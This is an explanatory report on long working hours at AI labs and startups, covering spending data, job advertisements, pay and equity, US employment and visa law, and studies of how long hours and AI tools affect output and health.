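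At the same company, other AI staff had enormous bargaining power. In 2025 Mark Zuckerberg offered researchers at rival labs pay packages worth many millions of dollars. The new recruits at TBD Lab, which develops Meta's models, worked near his desk in Menlo Park. On the day the Wall Street Journal article appeared, Meta cut about 600 jobs elsewhere in its AI division. PYMNTS reported that Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, told staff that smaller teams would need fewer conversations to reach a decision and that each person would be "more load-bearing". In other words, those who remained would each have more influence and more work.

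Meta competed for a small number of people with rare experience in training models, and it moved or dismissed others whose skills it considered easier to replace. People in both groups might hold the same job title, so it makes little sense to classify Meta's engineers in general as either directed staff or scarce experts.

### Long hours by choice

Many of the people who told the Wall Street Journal they were worn down also said they worked long hours by choice. Sewak said researchers have many good ideas and know they are competing against time, so they use their free hours to pursue ideas they don't want to leave unexplored. She was glad that "nerds are having our moment" and that top researchers were earning so much, though she thought many were still motivated by the work alone. Batson called the progress of AI the most interesting scientific question in the world.

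Batson also gave a moral reason for working hard, which was Anthropic's stated concern for ethical AI. He said he and his colleagues were trying to improve their understanding of models faster than the models changed, and he thought they were succeeding. The work reminded him of the early Covid-19 pandemic, when he helped in a hastily built testing laboratory. People who see their job as a response to an emergency will find it hard to justify going home, even if no manager asks them to stay.

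Chennapragada described a "second shift" that nobody had imposed on her. Her remedy was giving more of the work to AI. She wrote a browser extension that prompts her, whenever she opens a new tab, to consider how she could use AI for her task, and she told Microsoft employees that AI should be working around the clock instead of them. Engineers at Anthropic whose agents constantly wait for their replies might doubt that this will shorten the workday.

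Nathan Lambert's *Burning out*, published in Interconnects, gives the fullest explanation of why people accept the pace. Lambert trains Olmo, a family of openly available language models, but does not work for any of the large labs. He writes that he and his friends are affected too.

Lambert argues that as more companies compete and spend heavily on training, the quality a model needs to attract users keeps rising. Two years earlier, someone could improve one part of the process in their spare time and make a real difference. Now, he argues, a half-hearted effort costs a lot and produces a model nobody will use. Researchers still see plenty of possible improvements, but each takes more work or more computing power than it used to. People who want a place at the front of the field believe they are running out of time to get one, and Lambert thinks they are right.

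The work has also become harder to set aside. Around the launch of ChatGPT, post-training had two or three separate stages, and one or two people could manage some of the processes. Teams now combine many saved versions of a model and coordinate large data and algorithm projects, all of which have to be ready for a few releases a year. Lambert moved from ordinary research to something like a technical lead, trying to predict problems before they block other people. Keeping track of so much detail leaves less room for hobbies or peace of mind, and there is always another experiment to run or a colleague's code to review.

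Lambert compares this to rowing, which he did at Cornell University on a team that won three championships in four years. Rowers and model builders both work towards distant goals through much tedious effort, and both learn how they compare with their rivals only a few times a year. In between, it is hard to know whether an extra hour helped, which probably encourages people to put it in just in case. Lambert found 20 hours of training a week easy to combine with full-time study because he loved it. He sees many signs that OpenAI's core staff love their work in the same way, even on the most extreme schedules. However, he rejects the comparison with war as out of touch while real wars are going on.

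Lambert's analogy with athletes also gives a reason to work less, since athletes plan their rest. He thinks mental sharpness declines faster than physical performance when people don't recover, and that overwork pushes researchers towards narrower and less creative ideas. When he is close to burnout, his writing gets worse and he is slower to spot technical dead ends. If he is right, some of the hours researchers choose to work are making their models worse. But these are one person's impressions, and controlled studies are a better guide to how fatigue affects output.

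There is good reason to believe people who say they enjoy the work. Some of the Wall Street Journal's interviewees were multimillionaires who hadn't found time to spend their money, so financial need doesn't explain their hours. Many of them also had skills that other employers badly wanted.

But working by choice may mean only that nobody ordered the hours. An engineer who regularly went home at six might still miss out on good projects and good reviews. The BBC's former OpenAI employee suggests that leaving at that hour could be risky, and a Meta employee drafted onto the new team could choose only to join it or resign. A doctoral student who was catching up on training methods on a Saturday commented on Lambert's essay that nobody was forcing them, but that anyone who wasn't "all in" would miss every interesting project. In a rat race like this, each person chooses freely given what everyone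 else is doing, but many might prefer that everyone did less.

What reporters hear also depends on whom they interview. Current employees who give their names usually need their employer's approval, or at least have to face colleagues afterwards, so they have reason to sound enthusiastic. Former employees who speak anonymously have fewer reasons to be polite. People who can't stand the pace tend to leave, so even an honest survey of a lab's current staff would find a larger share of willing workers than a survey of everyone it had hired.

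### Illness and exhaustion

In July 2026 Lilian Weng announced that she was leaving her post at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI startup she had co-founded after working at OpenAI, citing long-term stress and health problems. According to IT之家's *AI竞赛背后，从业者健康成为新代价* (2026), which cites a Business Insider article, she told colleagues that she had been ill more often in the previous seven months than at any other time in her life and could no longer keep up the pace a startup required. She didn't name an illness.

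Weng's is the strongest case among prominent people because she herself linked her departure to stress and the pace of work. That doesn't prove work made her ill, since frequent illness has many causes and also makes a normal workload harder to bear. As a co-founder she had more control over the company's pace than an ordinary engineer, but apparently she either couldn't reduce it enough to stay or thought doing so would harm the company too much.

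The same article lists other executives whose illnesses are much weaker evidence. Fidji Simo, a senior executive at OpenAI, took medical leave in 2026 and later became a part-time adviser. She has postural orthostatic tachycardia syndrome, a chronic condition that causes palpitations, dizziness and fainting. Greg Yang, a co-founder of xAI, moved to an informal advisory role after he was diagnosed with Lyme disease, a tick-borne infection. He sometimes slept 12 hours a day and still didn't recover. A demanding job could make either condition worse or force a person to stop working sooner. But neither case shows that the company caused the illness, because people in every industry develop chronic diseases, and the press covers them when the patients are well known.

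IT之家 observes that the executives who leave are often one level below the chief executive, while chief executives stay. Chief executives might cope better because they control their own schedules, or they might find it harder to admit to illness, but there are too few cases to tell.

Amin Shali left Google in May 2026 after seeing its internal engineering systems fail more often. He told the BBC that Google had moved processors and memory to AI projects, leaving other teams to deal with the disruption, often through the night. Google declined to comment. Shali's sleep and health have improved since he left, which is some evidence that the job was at fault, although a rest from almost any job might help. If he is right about the cause of the disruption, the AI race also exhausts engineers who don't build the models and don't get a frontier researcher's pay or excitement in return.

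Lambert suspects that AI work is damaging families too. He points to a book about Apple's engineers in China, who travelled and worked so much that the company set up programmes to save their marriages. This is plausible, but he offers no cases from AI companies.

Some people find the subject of the work itself stressful. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported on stress among people who develop and test AI, including staff at Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. Four people told the newspaper that several institute employees had taken leave or had professional counselling for mental health difficulties, according to the Korean journalist 이 (2026), in *우리가 괴물을 만드는 건가”…'AI 위험' 부담 얼마나 크길래, 개발자 줄줄이 병가·퇴사*. They blamed intense testing before new model releases and the speed at which AI was spreading and improving.

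The institute is in another country, but it is a useful comparison because its staff have to keep up with the companies' releases but don't earn shares or bonuses from a successful launch. In April 2026 it was the only government body outside the United States with access to Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The testers may have had more than six days, since they could have started before the announcement. Still, public employees can evidently suffer from the companies' race too.

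Jacob Coxon, one of the former employees in New York Magazine's article, described a similar fear from inside the labs. Coxon, who worked on making models more capable and autonomous, joined OpenAI in 2023, moved to Anthropic in May 2026 and resigned four months later. At first the job felt much like any other mathematical research, and Coxon could leave the philosophical and strategic questions to other people. By the end, 不懂经 recounts, Coxon was frightened by what the next models might be able to do, and especially that AI research would start to escape human direction. Shorter hours would have done little to ease that fear. Such fear could make an engineer more careful, but it led Coxon to resign.

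Companies sometimes acknowledge that their staff need rest. OpenAI gave its employees a week off in July 2025. When everyone takes the same week off, nobody falls behind their colleagues and fewer messages pile up, but this can't remove the fear of falling behind other companies that are still working. Meta was trying to hire researchers from its rivals at the time, so OpenAI had a commercial reason as well as a humane one to keep its people content. Three months later, the Wall Street Journal reported that top researchers at the big labs were working 80 to 100 hours a week.

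## Spending records, job advertisements, pay and employment law

Card payments, job advertisements, company accounts and statutes don't depend on anyone's memory of how hard they worked, but none of them measures working hours directly. These sources are more informative about what engineers earn and what they can afford to refuse.

### Saturday meals on company cards

The best-known evidence of weekend work in San Francisco comes from Ramp, which issues payment cards to businesses. Ara Kharazian, its lead economist, used restaurant meals, deliveries and takeaways that employees of San Francisco companies had charged to their employers to calculate what share of the week's purchases fell in each hour. The method assumes that people seldom charge a Saturday dinner to their employer unless they are working. Ramp's *Our data shows San Francisco tech workers are working Saturdays* (2025) compares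 January to August 2025 with the same months of 2024.

Kharazian used shares rather than totals because card use was growing anyway. Suppose a company's staff buy 1,000 meals a week, 50 of them on Saturday. If the company doubles in size and nobody's habits change, staff will buy 100 meals on Saturday, but Saturday's share will still be 5%. The share rises only if Saturday meals grow faster than the rest.

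In 2025 the share jumped between about noon and midnight on Saturdays. Ramp had seen no such rise in 2024 or 2023. It called the jump "pronounced" but gave no percentage in its text. In an interview for KQED's *Hustle Culture is Back in Silicon Valley*, Kharazian estimated that 40,000 to 60,000 more people in San Francisco were working at weekends, and called the increase in the share of employees spending this way "still pretty modest".

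In New York, the main comparison group, the Saturday rise was about a quarter as large and came mostly after 8 p.m., which looks more like late dinners than an extra working day. The pattern was faint across the country. Kharazian later told Quartz that the change wasn't happening in New York at all, which is a little stronger than the written analysis supports.

The estimate of 40,000 to 60,000 people is far too large to describe the frontier labs, because Anthropic and OpenAI had only about 4,000 employees between them around that time. Even if all of them had started working weekends in 2025, they would explain only about a tenth of the increase. Ramp found the rise in many sectors, although its customers lean towards companies that adopt technology early. Its records may also miss many lab employees, because an engineer who eats at the office on a Saturday leaves no restaurant bill. OpenAI's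 job advertisement *Research Engineer, Codex* offers daily meals in the company's offices.

Kharazian concluded that "996 is real", but meal purchases don't show how long someone worked. An engineer who comes in for lunch and leaves at three may have the same spending record as one who stays until nine.

### Other explanations for the Saturday meals

The return to offices is the most serious rival explanation. Visits to San Francisco offices rose 21.6% in the year to July 2025, more than in any other big business centre in a study of mobile foot traffic, according to Axios' *San Francisco office visits are up 21.6% from last year* (2025). Most attendance rules apply to weekdays, so on their own they should have raised weekday meals and lowered Saturday's share. But they may also have moved some weekend work from home to the office. Someone who used to work at home on Saturdays and eat their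 own food might now go to the office and order dinner on the company's card. Saturday's share of meals could then have risen without any increase in Saturday work.

Kharazian connects the rise with the return to offices, and San Francisco led the other cities in both, but it is unclear how strong the return was. The San Francisco Office of Economic Analysis' *Status of the San Francisco Economy* (2025) describes office attendance and employees' foot traffic that summer as "more flat" than the recovery in public transport.

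People may also have moved work from weekdays to weekends without working more. In a 2023 survey, 10% of hybrid workers were not working on any given weekday, while 56% worked a full day on any given Saturday (Fortune, 2023). By 2026, 74% of employees in another survey did some work on a typical Sunday (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The 4-day workweek died at some point in the 2020s*). The head of Owl Labs, the video-conferencing company behind that survey, suggested that some were making up for time they had taken off during the week. But these national habits don't explain why Saturday meals rose so much more in San Francisco than elsewhere.

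The city's weekends have also become busier for reasons unrelated to work. *Data Reveals Downtown San Francisco's Evolution Beyond the 9 to 5* (Bobde, 2026) found that Saturday foot traffic downtown had recovered to 75% of its 2019 level, while weekday traffic had recovered to only about half, and credited dining, events and leisure. The trend predates the talk of 996. Weekends accounted for 28% of the city's restaurant transactions in one payment company's data in 2019 and 34% in 2023, according to Axios' *Weekend restaurant traffic is on the rise in San Francisco* (2024). Crowded weekend streets are therefore weak evidence of overwork. Leisure is a less likely explanation for Ramp's figures, because people don't normally charge it to their employer.

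Ramp doesn't say whether it followed the same companies in both years. If many young startups that already worked on Saturdays became customers in 2025, the share would have risen even if no company had changed its habits. More people were probably in San Francisco offices on Saturdays in 2025 than a year before, but it is much less certain that they worked more hours in total.

### Hours in job advertisements

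Several startups tell applicants that they will work long hours. The biology software company LatchBio specifies Monday to Saturday in the office, Quartz reports. Wordware, a San Francisco startup with nine employees, told people to apply only if they wanted to "grind" and work late nights. Sonatic, whose chief executive was 21, required work on site seven days a week and offered free housing and a subscription to a dating service, according to Axios' *Overwork is so back*. Greptile warns candidates about its hours at the first interview. Its typical day runs from 9 a.m. to 11 p.m., with work on Saturdays and sometimes Sundays, according to a message quoted in fritinancy's *Number of the week*. At 14 hours a day, a six-day week would total 84 hours.

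Rilla, the New York startup that advertised for people excited about 70-hour weeks, asks for about 60 hours a week in another advertisement, which offers a salary of $200,000 to $285,000 and $1,500 a month towards rent.

Applicants who read such an advertisement can look elsewhere, but employees whose company is acquired may face the same terms without having applied for them. Cognition, which makes a coding agent, expects more than 80 hours of work a week. Orosz reports that when it bought the startup Windsurf in 2025, Cognition's chief executive acknowledged that Windsurf's staff hadn't expected to join such a company, and Cognition offered buyouts to those who didn't want to stay.

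The frontier labs' advertisements are quite different. OpenAI describes the Codex post as "high-agency" and lists nine kinds of work, but gives no weekly hours. For another research post, it asks for three days a week in the office. Anthropic offers flexible working hours in *Research Engineer, Universes* and expects staff to be in an office at least a quarter of the time. xAI comes closest to warning of long hours. Its *Member of Technical Staff* (2026) says that "work ethic" is important, but doesn't specify how many hours.

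People at the labs don't necessarily work shorter weeks. During the Codex sprint, French-Owen worked at least as long as many of these startups demand. A lab's expectations can also come from its leaders rather than its recruiters. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin, for example, told its AI staff that 60 hours a week was the "sweet spot" for productivity. Startups may state their hours because they need everyone to keep the founders' schedule, while a large lab has some jobs that require sprints and many that don't. Writers pick out the most startling advertisements, so these examples can't show what proportion of startups make such demands.

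### Who can accept these terms

Orosz points out that compulsory long hours exclude people with family duties and those with long commutes. High rents make commutes longer, because people who need a larger home often have to live further from the office. Quartz notes that these hours particularly disadvantage women, who are more likely to care for children or ageing parents.

The large labs offer benefits that should help employees care for their families. OpenAI advertises up to 24 weeks of paid parental leave for employees who give birth, up to 20 weeks for other parents and up to eight weeks to care for a relative. Employees may not feel able to take all of this leave. French-Owen cut his paternity leave short to help launch Codex.

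Startups that demand long hours tend to hire young people. Rilla's chief executive, Sebastian Jimenez, told Fortune (2025) that most of its recruits were former founders or top-level college athletes who had just graduated. Axios describes a growing age gap in the industry, with the youngest working hardest and older colleagues taking a more relaxed view. Less is known about ages at the frontier labs. Anthropic's shift away from junior hiring suggests its technical staff may be getting more experienced, and many of them presumably have children.

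Age probably affects who challenges an executive. A 23-year-old in a first job may never have seen a careful product release, and so have little basis for saying that a release is rushed. They also need a good reference, and in 2025 the job market for beginners was poor. Quartz reported an unemployment rate of 4.8% among recent graduates, above the overall average, and a 7% fall in postings for junior roles over the year. But someone without children or a mortgage can afford to lose a job more easily than a colleague who supports a family. Young staff are therefore not necessarily more obedient, but a company that hires only people who can work every evening excludes many who have experience of other employers.

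### Salaries

California requires employers with at least 15 staff to include a pay range in job advertisements, so the labs' salaries are fairly easy to find. The range doesn't have to include bonuses or shares.

OpenAI offered early-career researchers $295,000 a year in its *Research Scientist / Research Engineer* advertisement (2026). It advertises $295,000 to $445,000 for people to work on automating its own research, in *Research Engineer / Research Scientist / AI Systems Engineer, RSI*, and $380,000 to $500,000 for the Codex post. Anthropic has advertised one engineering job at $315,000 to $340,000, while its Universes post, building training environments for agents, pays $500,000 to $850,000. At xAI, the general post pays $324,000 to $396,000, and the *Member of Technical Staff* post in model training pays $180,000 to $600,000.

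These advertisements suggest an ordinary technical salary at a frontier lab is between $300,000 and $500,000, excluding shares. The advertisements aren't a random sample, and the salary range for a vacancy doesn't show what current staff are paid.

Anthropic spent $1.7 billion on its employees in one quarter of 2026, or $107,000 per person per month (Kabir, 2026, *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*). That is nearly $1.3 million a year for each employee, including recruiters and sales staff, and well above the top salary in any of these advertisements. Shares probably explain most of the difference, since companies normally count share awards as a staff cost. The figure is also an average across all staff, so a small number of very large awards could put it far above what a typical engineer gets.

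Anthropic could afford to hire more people instead of asking its current staff to work longer. At this rate, doubling its staff would cost about $6.8 billion a year, and Mowshowitz puts its money in hand at $131 billion. Its computing commitments are far larger, so not all of that money is free to spend. Still, a shortage of money for salaries is a poor explanation for the long hours there. More likely, the company can't find enough people with the right skills, or new hires don't become useful in time for the next launch.

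### Shares and the cost of leaving

A company usually grants shares when someone joins, and they vest over about four years. Commonly, a quarter vest after the first year and the rest vest monthly or quarterly. In late 2025, OpenAI dropped the initial waiting period for new staff, which made it easier for them to leave early with some vested shares.

Resigning can be expensive because engineers forfeit their unvested shares. If an engineer receives shares worth $1.6 million that vest evenly over four years and resigns after 18 months, they keep $600,000 worth and give up $1 million. If the share price has doubled by then, they give up $2 million. An engineer who wants to leave over a careless release therefore loses the most when the company is doing well, which is also when its decisions affect the most people. A rival lab can make up much of this loss with a new grant, so the loss deters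 engineers from leaving the industry more than from moving to another lab.

Employees of a private company generally can't sell their shares until the company arranges a sale to investors or lists on a stock exchange. In October 2025 OpenAI let current and former staff sell $6.6 billion of shares at a price that valued the company at $500 billion. Its valuation more than doubled over the next 13 months, so anyone who sold everything missed a large gain. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO* notes that a listing could let Anthropic's employees sell shares they have earned. The company has considered an unusual arrangement for those sales, according to The Information's *Anthropic Considers Unusual Plan for Employee Stock Sales After It Goes Public*. A listing may keep people in their jobs while they wait to sell, then give many of them enough money to leave or to argue with less fear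 of dismissal.

Shares in a small startup may end up worthless or make an employee rich. Orosz thinks most people would accept 80-hour weeks for one to three years if they could then leave with $10 million. Even at a successful startup, though, the rewards can be very uneven. Google hired about 40 of Windsurf's staff in 2025, and some of the engineers may have made $10 million, but many of their colleagues ended up at Cognition, where 80-hour weeks are the norm.

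### The 2025 offers and who stayed

Meta's offers to researchers in 2025 were far outside the normal range. In June, Sam Altman said Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, replied that only a few people in leadership roles could expect such sums, and that the offers weren't simple signing bonuses. Lucas Beyer, one of three researchers who moved from OpenAI's Zurich office to Meta, denied receiving a $100 million signing bonus. Altman had an interest in making Meta's recruits look greedy, and Bosworth had an interest in calming existing staff who were earning less.

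The New York Times reported in July 2025 that Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, had turned down an offer from Meta of about $125 million over four years. Meta doubled the offer after Zuckerberg met him, bringing it to about $62 million a year, more than 200 times OpenAI's salary for an early-career researcher. Deitke could clearly bargain with Meta, but his case is little guide to the position of an engineer who maintains Meta's servers, except that it shows the company could have afforded to pay that engineer more.

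The venture capital firm SignalFire estimated in 2025 that 80% of Anthropic's employees were still with the company two years after joining, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. It also found that engineers were eight times as likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic as the other way, and that the ratio between DeepMind and Anthropic was almost eleven to one in Anthropic's favor.

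These numbers suggest that engineers at the large labs had real alternatives and often took them. They are weaker evidence that Anthropic treated its staff better. Anthropic was small and hiring quickly, so more people would probably have moved to it than from it even if both companies had been equally pleasant to work at. Most of its present staff also joined after 2024, so a two-year retention rate from 2025 can't describe them.

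California makes it easier for engineers to move between AI companies because its courts don't enforce agreements that bar people from joining a competitor. An engineer can leave OpenAI on Friday and start at Anthropic on Monday, provided they take no trade secrets with them. Employers therefore have to rely on money, interesting work or belief in the mission to keep people.

### What an extra hour earns

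An engineer can have a high annual income but a fairly ordinary hourly rate. For example, an engineer might work 48 weeks a year for a salary of $300,000 and shares with a face value of $400,000 for each year of work. If the shares have a 25% chance of paying out in full and a 75% chance of being worth nothing, their expected value is $100,000, so the job is worth $400,000 a year before tax.

| Value per hour | 45 hours a week (2,160 a year) | 80 hours a week (3,840 a year) |
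|---|---|---|
| Salary alone | $139 | $78 |
| Salary and shares with a 25% chance of paying out | $185 | $104 |
| Salary and shares certain to pay out | $324 | $182 |

If the shares have a 25% chance of paying out, working 80 hours a week instead of 45 cuts the value of each hour by 44%. An 80-hour job with shares that were certain to pay out would still be worth slightly less per hour than a 45-hour job with the risky shares.

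The engineer may hope that the extra work will make the company more likely to succeed. If the extra 1,680 hours a year raised the chance of a payout from 25% to 50%, the shares would be worth another $100,000 on average, or about $60 for each extra hour. One engineer might conceivably make that much difference in a startup of nine people, but in a company of 5,000, one person's effort hardly affects the share price. The extra hours there earn almost nothing through the shares the engineer already holds. They could still lead to a promotion, a better project or a larger grant next year, especially where managers treat long hours as a sign of commitment.

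This calculation leaves out the pleasure of the work and assumes that a 25% chance of $400,000 is as good as $100,000 in cash. Most people would prefer the cash, particularly if they have rent to pay, which makes the long-hours job less attractive to them. People who find the research fascinating might still take it.

### Why there is no overtime pay

The federal Fair Labor Standards Act generally requires employers to pay time and a half after 40 hours a week. California also requires it after eight hours in a day, and double pay after twelve. Neither federal nor California law limits the weekly hours of adults in office jobs. Overtime pay is the main legal restraint on long hours, and most engineers at frontier labs don't qualify for it.

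Federal and California overtime laws both exempt certain professional, administrative and computer employees who meet tests of pay and duties. The federal salary threshold is $684 a week, or about $35,600 a year. California's exemption for software professionals required $122,573 a year in 2026. The lowest salary in the labs' advertisements above is well over both thresholds. California also requires software professionals to be highly skilled and to spend most of their time on intellectual or creative work that calls for discretion and independent judgment. Researchers who don't write software for a living can usually qualify under the separate exemption for professionals.

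Employers pay nothing extra when an exempt engineer works an additional hour. An employee entitled to overtime who earned $300,000 for a 40-hour week would be paid about $144 an hour. An 80-hour week would add at least $8,650 to that week's wages, so a manager would have to decide whether the extra work was worth the money, a decision that isn't necessary for an exempt engineer. OpenAI's advertisement promises overtime pay "if the role is non-exempt", but at these salaries few research engineers are likely to benefit.

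Under the duties test, the law denies engineers overtime partly on the assumption that they use their own judgment. Whatever the job title, an engineer who mostly carried out detailed instructions could argue that the company had classified the job wrongly. The video game company Electronic Arts, based in Redwood City, faced such claims after employees complained of extreme hours in 2004. It settled with artists for $15.6 million and with programmers for $14.9 million. It also made some junior artists eligible for overtime, but they lost their eligibility for share options. Engineers at a frontier lab would probably have a harder case, because they typically have more freedom over their methods, and few would want to give up their shares.

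### At-will employment and visas

Most American jobs, including those at the labs, are at-will, which means the employer can dismiss someone, or the employee can leave, at any time without giving a good reason. Among other exceptions, a company can't dismiss people because of their race or sex, or because they refused to break the law. But refusing to work on Sunday, or saying that a launch date is too early, isn't by itself protected. OpenAI's Codex advertisement describes the job as at-will and reserves the right to change pay at any time because of performance, company results or market conditions.

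At-will employment suits engineers with several other offers, since they can threaten to leave immediately. For engineers who would struggle to find another job, the employer's freedom to dismiss them matters more. According to former staff, Meta told employees to join an AI team or resign. At-will employment makes this possible because an American employer can usually change someone's duties and pay unless a contract says otherwise.

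A work visa can weaken an engineer's position further. The H-1B, the most common visa for skilled workers, depends on an employer's petition for a specific job. If the job ends, the worker generally has up to 60 days to find a new sponsor, obtain another immigration status or leave the country. An engineer on a visa who quits in protest therefore risks losing income, as a citizen would, and may also have to move a family abroad and take children out of school.

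People on the visa can change jobs, and can start work as soon as the new employer files its own petition. Well-known researchers can also seek an O-1 visa, for people of extraordinary ability, though this needs a sponsor too. Anthropic says that it employs an immigration lawyer and makes every reasonable effort to get visas for people it hires, but that it can't sponsor every role or candidate. For a researcher whom several labs want, 60 days may be plenty of time to find a new sponsor. A less experienced engineer might spend that long interviewing, and some small startups won't sponsor anyone.

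Applicants born in India often wait more than a decade for permanent residence because of annual limits by country, and changing employers at certain stages can force them to repeat part of the process. An engineer in that position may put up with a bad schedule or keep quiet about a rushed test, even while earning several hundred thousand dollars a year.

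## Measured effects of long hours and of working with AI tools

It is hard to measure whether engineers at AI labs get more done in an 80-hour week than in a 50-hour one, because a week's work may be an idea, a failed experiment or a repair. The best evidence on very long weeks comes from British munitions factories in the First World War, where investigators could count what people made.

### Output in the munitions factories

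*The Productivity of Working Hours* (Pencavel, 2014) analyses the hours and output of British munition workers during the First World War. The government suspended its limits on factory hours in 1914, and weeks of 70 to 90 hours became common for men. Investigators for a government committee on the workers' health later collected the data from the factories' wage records. The workers didn't know that anyone would study them, so they had no reason to behave differently.

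His main data are 122 weekly observations from a large factory in the Midlands, mostly from 1916. Each gives the average hours and output of one of four groups: about 100 women, another 40 women, 56 men and 15 teenage boys. Each group did a single step in making munitions, such as cutting a screw thread. Their weeks ranged from 24 to 72.5 hours.

Below 49 hours a week, output rose in proportion to hours. Above that, each extra hour added less than the one before. Output peaked at about 63 hours, and people who worked 70 hours produced about as much as people who worked 56.

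The gains from extra hours were small. By Pencavel's estimates, someone who works *x* hours beyond 49 adds *x* − 0.036*x*² ordinary hours of output, where an ordinary hour is what a worker produced in one hour of a short week. For a 56-hour week, *x* is 7, so the extra output is 7 − 1.8, or about 5.2 ordinary hours.

| Hours worked in the week | Output in ordinary hours | Output per hour worked |
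|---|---|---|
| 49 | 49.0 | 1.00 |
| 56 | 54.2 | 0.97 |
| 63 | 56.0 | 0.89 |
| 70 | 54.1 | 0.77 |

Raising the work week from 56 to 63 hours adds less output than two ordinary hours would, and raising it from 63 to 70 reduces total output. Few of the observed weeks were that long, so Pencavel concludes more cautiously that output hardly depended on hours above 60.

The lack of a day off explains part of the loss. Weeks that included Sunday work produced about 10% less than weeks of the same length that didn't. Once Pencavel allows for this, output peaks at 68 hours instead of 63. A 996 schedule leaves Sunday free, and on these estimates its 23 hours beyond 49 would produce about as much as nine ordinary hours. The weeks of 80 to 100 hours that researchers described to the Wall Street Journal are longer than any in the data.

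An employer who pays time and a half spends as much on the seven hours from 49 to 56 as on 10.5 ordinary hours, but gets the output of 5.2. Most engineers at the labs are exempt from overtime pay, so a company competing with other labs may want these hours even when they add very little output.

### From shells to research

These figures may not apply to AI research, since they don't apply even to all munitions work. Pencavel also studied 43 women who did the heaviest job in shell-making, and their output stayed roughly proportional to their hours up to 63 a week. He concludes that when fatigue sets in depends on the worker and the task.

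Fatigue could matter either more or less for AI researchers and engineers than it did for munitions workers, who repeated one operation all week. A researcher's whole month may depend on one good idea, which could come in the sixtieth hour at the office or on a walk. A tired researcher can also choose the wrong experiment and waste computing time worth far more than the extra hours. An engineer on call during a training run is useful partly just for being there when a machine fails.

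The wartime data probably understate fatigue in some ways, because they cover only people well enough to come to work, and patriotism may have kept tired workers going. A strong belief in a lab's mission might do the same for an engineer.

Mistakes may be a better guide than output to how long hours affect safety testing, because an engineer who writes as much code as usual at midnight could still overlook more faults in it. Pencavel cites a study of more than 10,000 American workers in which working at least 12 hours a day was associated with a 37% higher injury rate, and working at least 60 hours a week with a 23% higher rate. In another study, hospital nurses were more likely to make errors on shifts longer than 12 hours. Neither study randomly assigned hours, so other differences between the jobs could explain some of the increase.

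Sprints might also reduce output after they end. *Recovery from work and the productivity of working hours* (Pencavel, 2016) used munitions records to examine whether people work less well after a long week because they haven't had time to recover. If so, a team that sprints towards a launch would work less well just after it, when users start finding faults.

### Stroke and heart disease

In 2021, the World Health Organization and the International Labour Organization estimated that people who work 55 hours or more a week have a 35% higher risk of stroke than people who work 35 to 40 hours, and a 17% higher risk of dying from ischaemic heart disease, in which narrowed arteries reduce blood flow to the heart. They attributed about 745,000 deaths in 2016 to working 55 hours or more a week.

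These percentages are relative, so they mean little without the underlying risk. If 10 in every 10,000 engineers of a certain age would have a stroke over some period while working normal hours, a 35% increase would raise that to 13 or 14. Most of the deaths were among people aged 60 to 79 who had worked long hours in middle age or later, so the estimates are a poor guide to how two years at a startup affect a healthy 25-year-old. The estimates also combine observational studies, which can't fully separate the effect of long hours from other differences between people who work them and people who work normal hours.

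A 55-hour week is not extreme by the industry's standards. The former OpenAI employee who told the BBC about moving to an easier job was still working 50 to 60 hours a week in the new job.

### From writing code to directing agents

AI agents have changed what engineers do during their working hours. Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, said in January 2026 that AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of the company's code, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. A senior researcher at OpenAI said he no longer wrote code by hand.

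An engineer who wants to add a feature now describes it to an AI agent, perhaps with tests the code must pass. The agent reads the existing code, makes changes, runs the tests and tries again if they fail. Meanwhile the engineer asks a second agent to fix a bug and a third to analyse last night's experiment. When the first agent stops with a question or a finished change, the engineer has to remember the task, read the new code and decide whether to trust it.

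This work is closer to a manager's than a programmer's. Engineers have more to decide, but they also spend much of the day responding to requests, now from software as well as colleagues. Checking code is also easier to skimp on than writing it, because a reviewer can approve code without understanding it, especially when four other agents are waiting for review, while a programmer usually can't write code to solve a problem without understanding the problem.

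### The Berkeley study

Xingqi Maggie Ye, a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, and Aruna Ranganathan, an associate professor there, studied how people adapted to AI tools at an American technology company of about 200 people from April to December 2025. According to Isarta's *Does AI Reduce Work… or Increase Pressure?*, they observed its offices two days a week and interviewed about 40 people from several departments, including engineering, product and design. ITPro reports that the company offered everyone AI subscriptions but didn't require anyone to use them.

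The employees worked faster, took on a wider range of tasks and worked during more hours of the day, often without being asked. Sociologists call this work intensification, which means more tasks, a faster pace or fewer pauses within the working day.

In an interview with Laura Counts of Berkeley's business school, Ye explained how it happened. People began doing tasks that a colleague would once have done, or that nobody would have attempted. Starting a task had become so easy that they sent prompts at lunch, before meetings or in the evening. They also worked on several tasks at once, and some people ran AI agents in the background while they reviewed code or sat in meetings. According to TechSpot, they also had to check what the AI produced.

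People described momentum and a sense of being able to do more when they talked about a particular moment with the tools, but when they looked back on their work as a whole, some said they felt busier, more stretched and less able to switch off. This contrast surprised Ye most. Engineers at the labs who describe their work as both thrilling and exhausting may be experiencing the same thing.

Ye also told Counts that extra effort that began as enthusiasm could become compulsory for everyone, as colleagues and managers come to expect the higher output. She predicts that constant switching and lost rest could eventually impair people's judgment and lead to more errors. Her remedies include collecting less urgent AI output to deal with later, and pausing before a major decision to hear one argument against it.

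The company was too small to be one of the large labs. The study also had no comparison group, so the workload might have grown partly for other reasons, such as new customers or an upcoming launch. It is better evidence of how people come to take on more work than of how many hours AI adds. The researchers were not selling an AI tool or a remedy for overwork, so they had less stake in the findings than most who have published on the subject.

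### ActivTrak's records

ActivTrak, which sells software that monitors employees' computer use, analysed a much larger sample of 9,140 office workers at 467 companies between April and September 2026. Tech Times UK's *AI Was Supposed to Make Work Easier* (2026) reports that AI users' workdays averaged 8.4 to 9.1 hours, depending on how much they used the tools, compared with 7.6 hours for non-users. Heavy users, who spent more than 45 minutes a day on AI tools, concentrated for an average of 37.8 minutes without interruption, while light users averaged 48.2 minutes.

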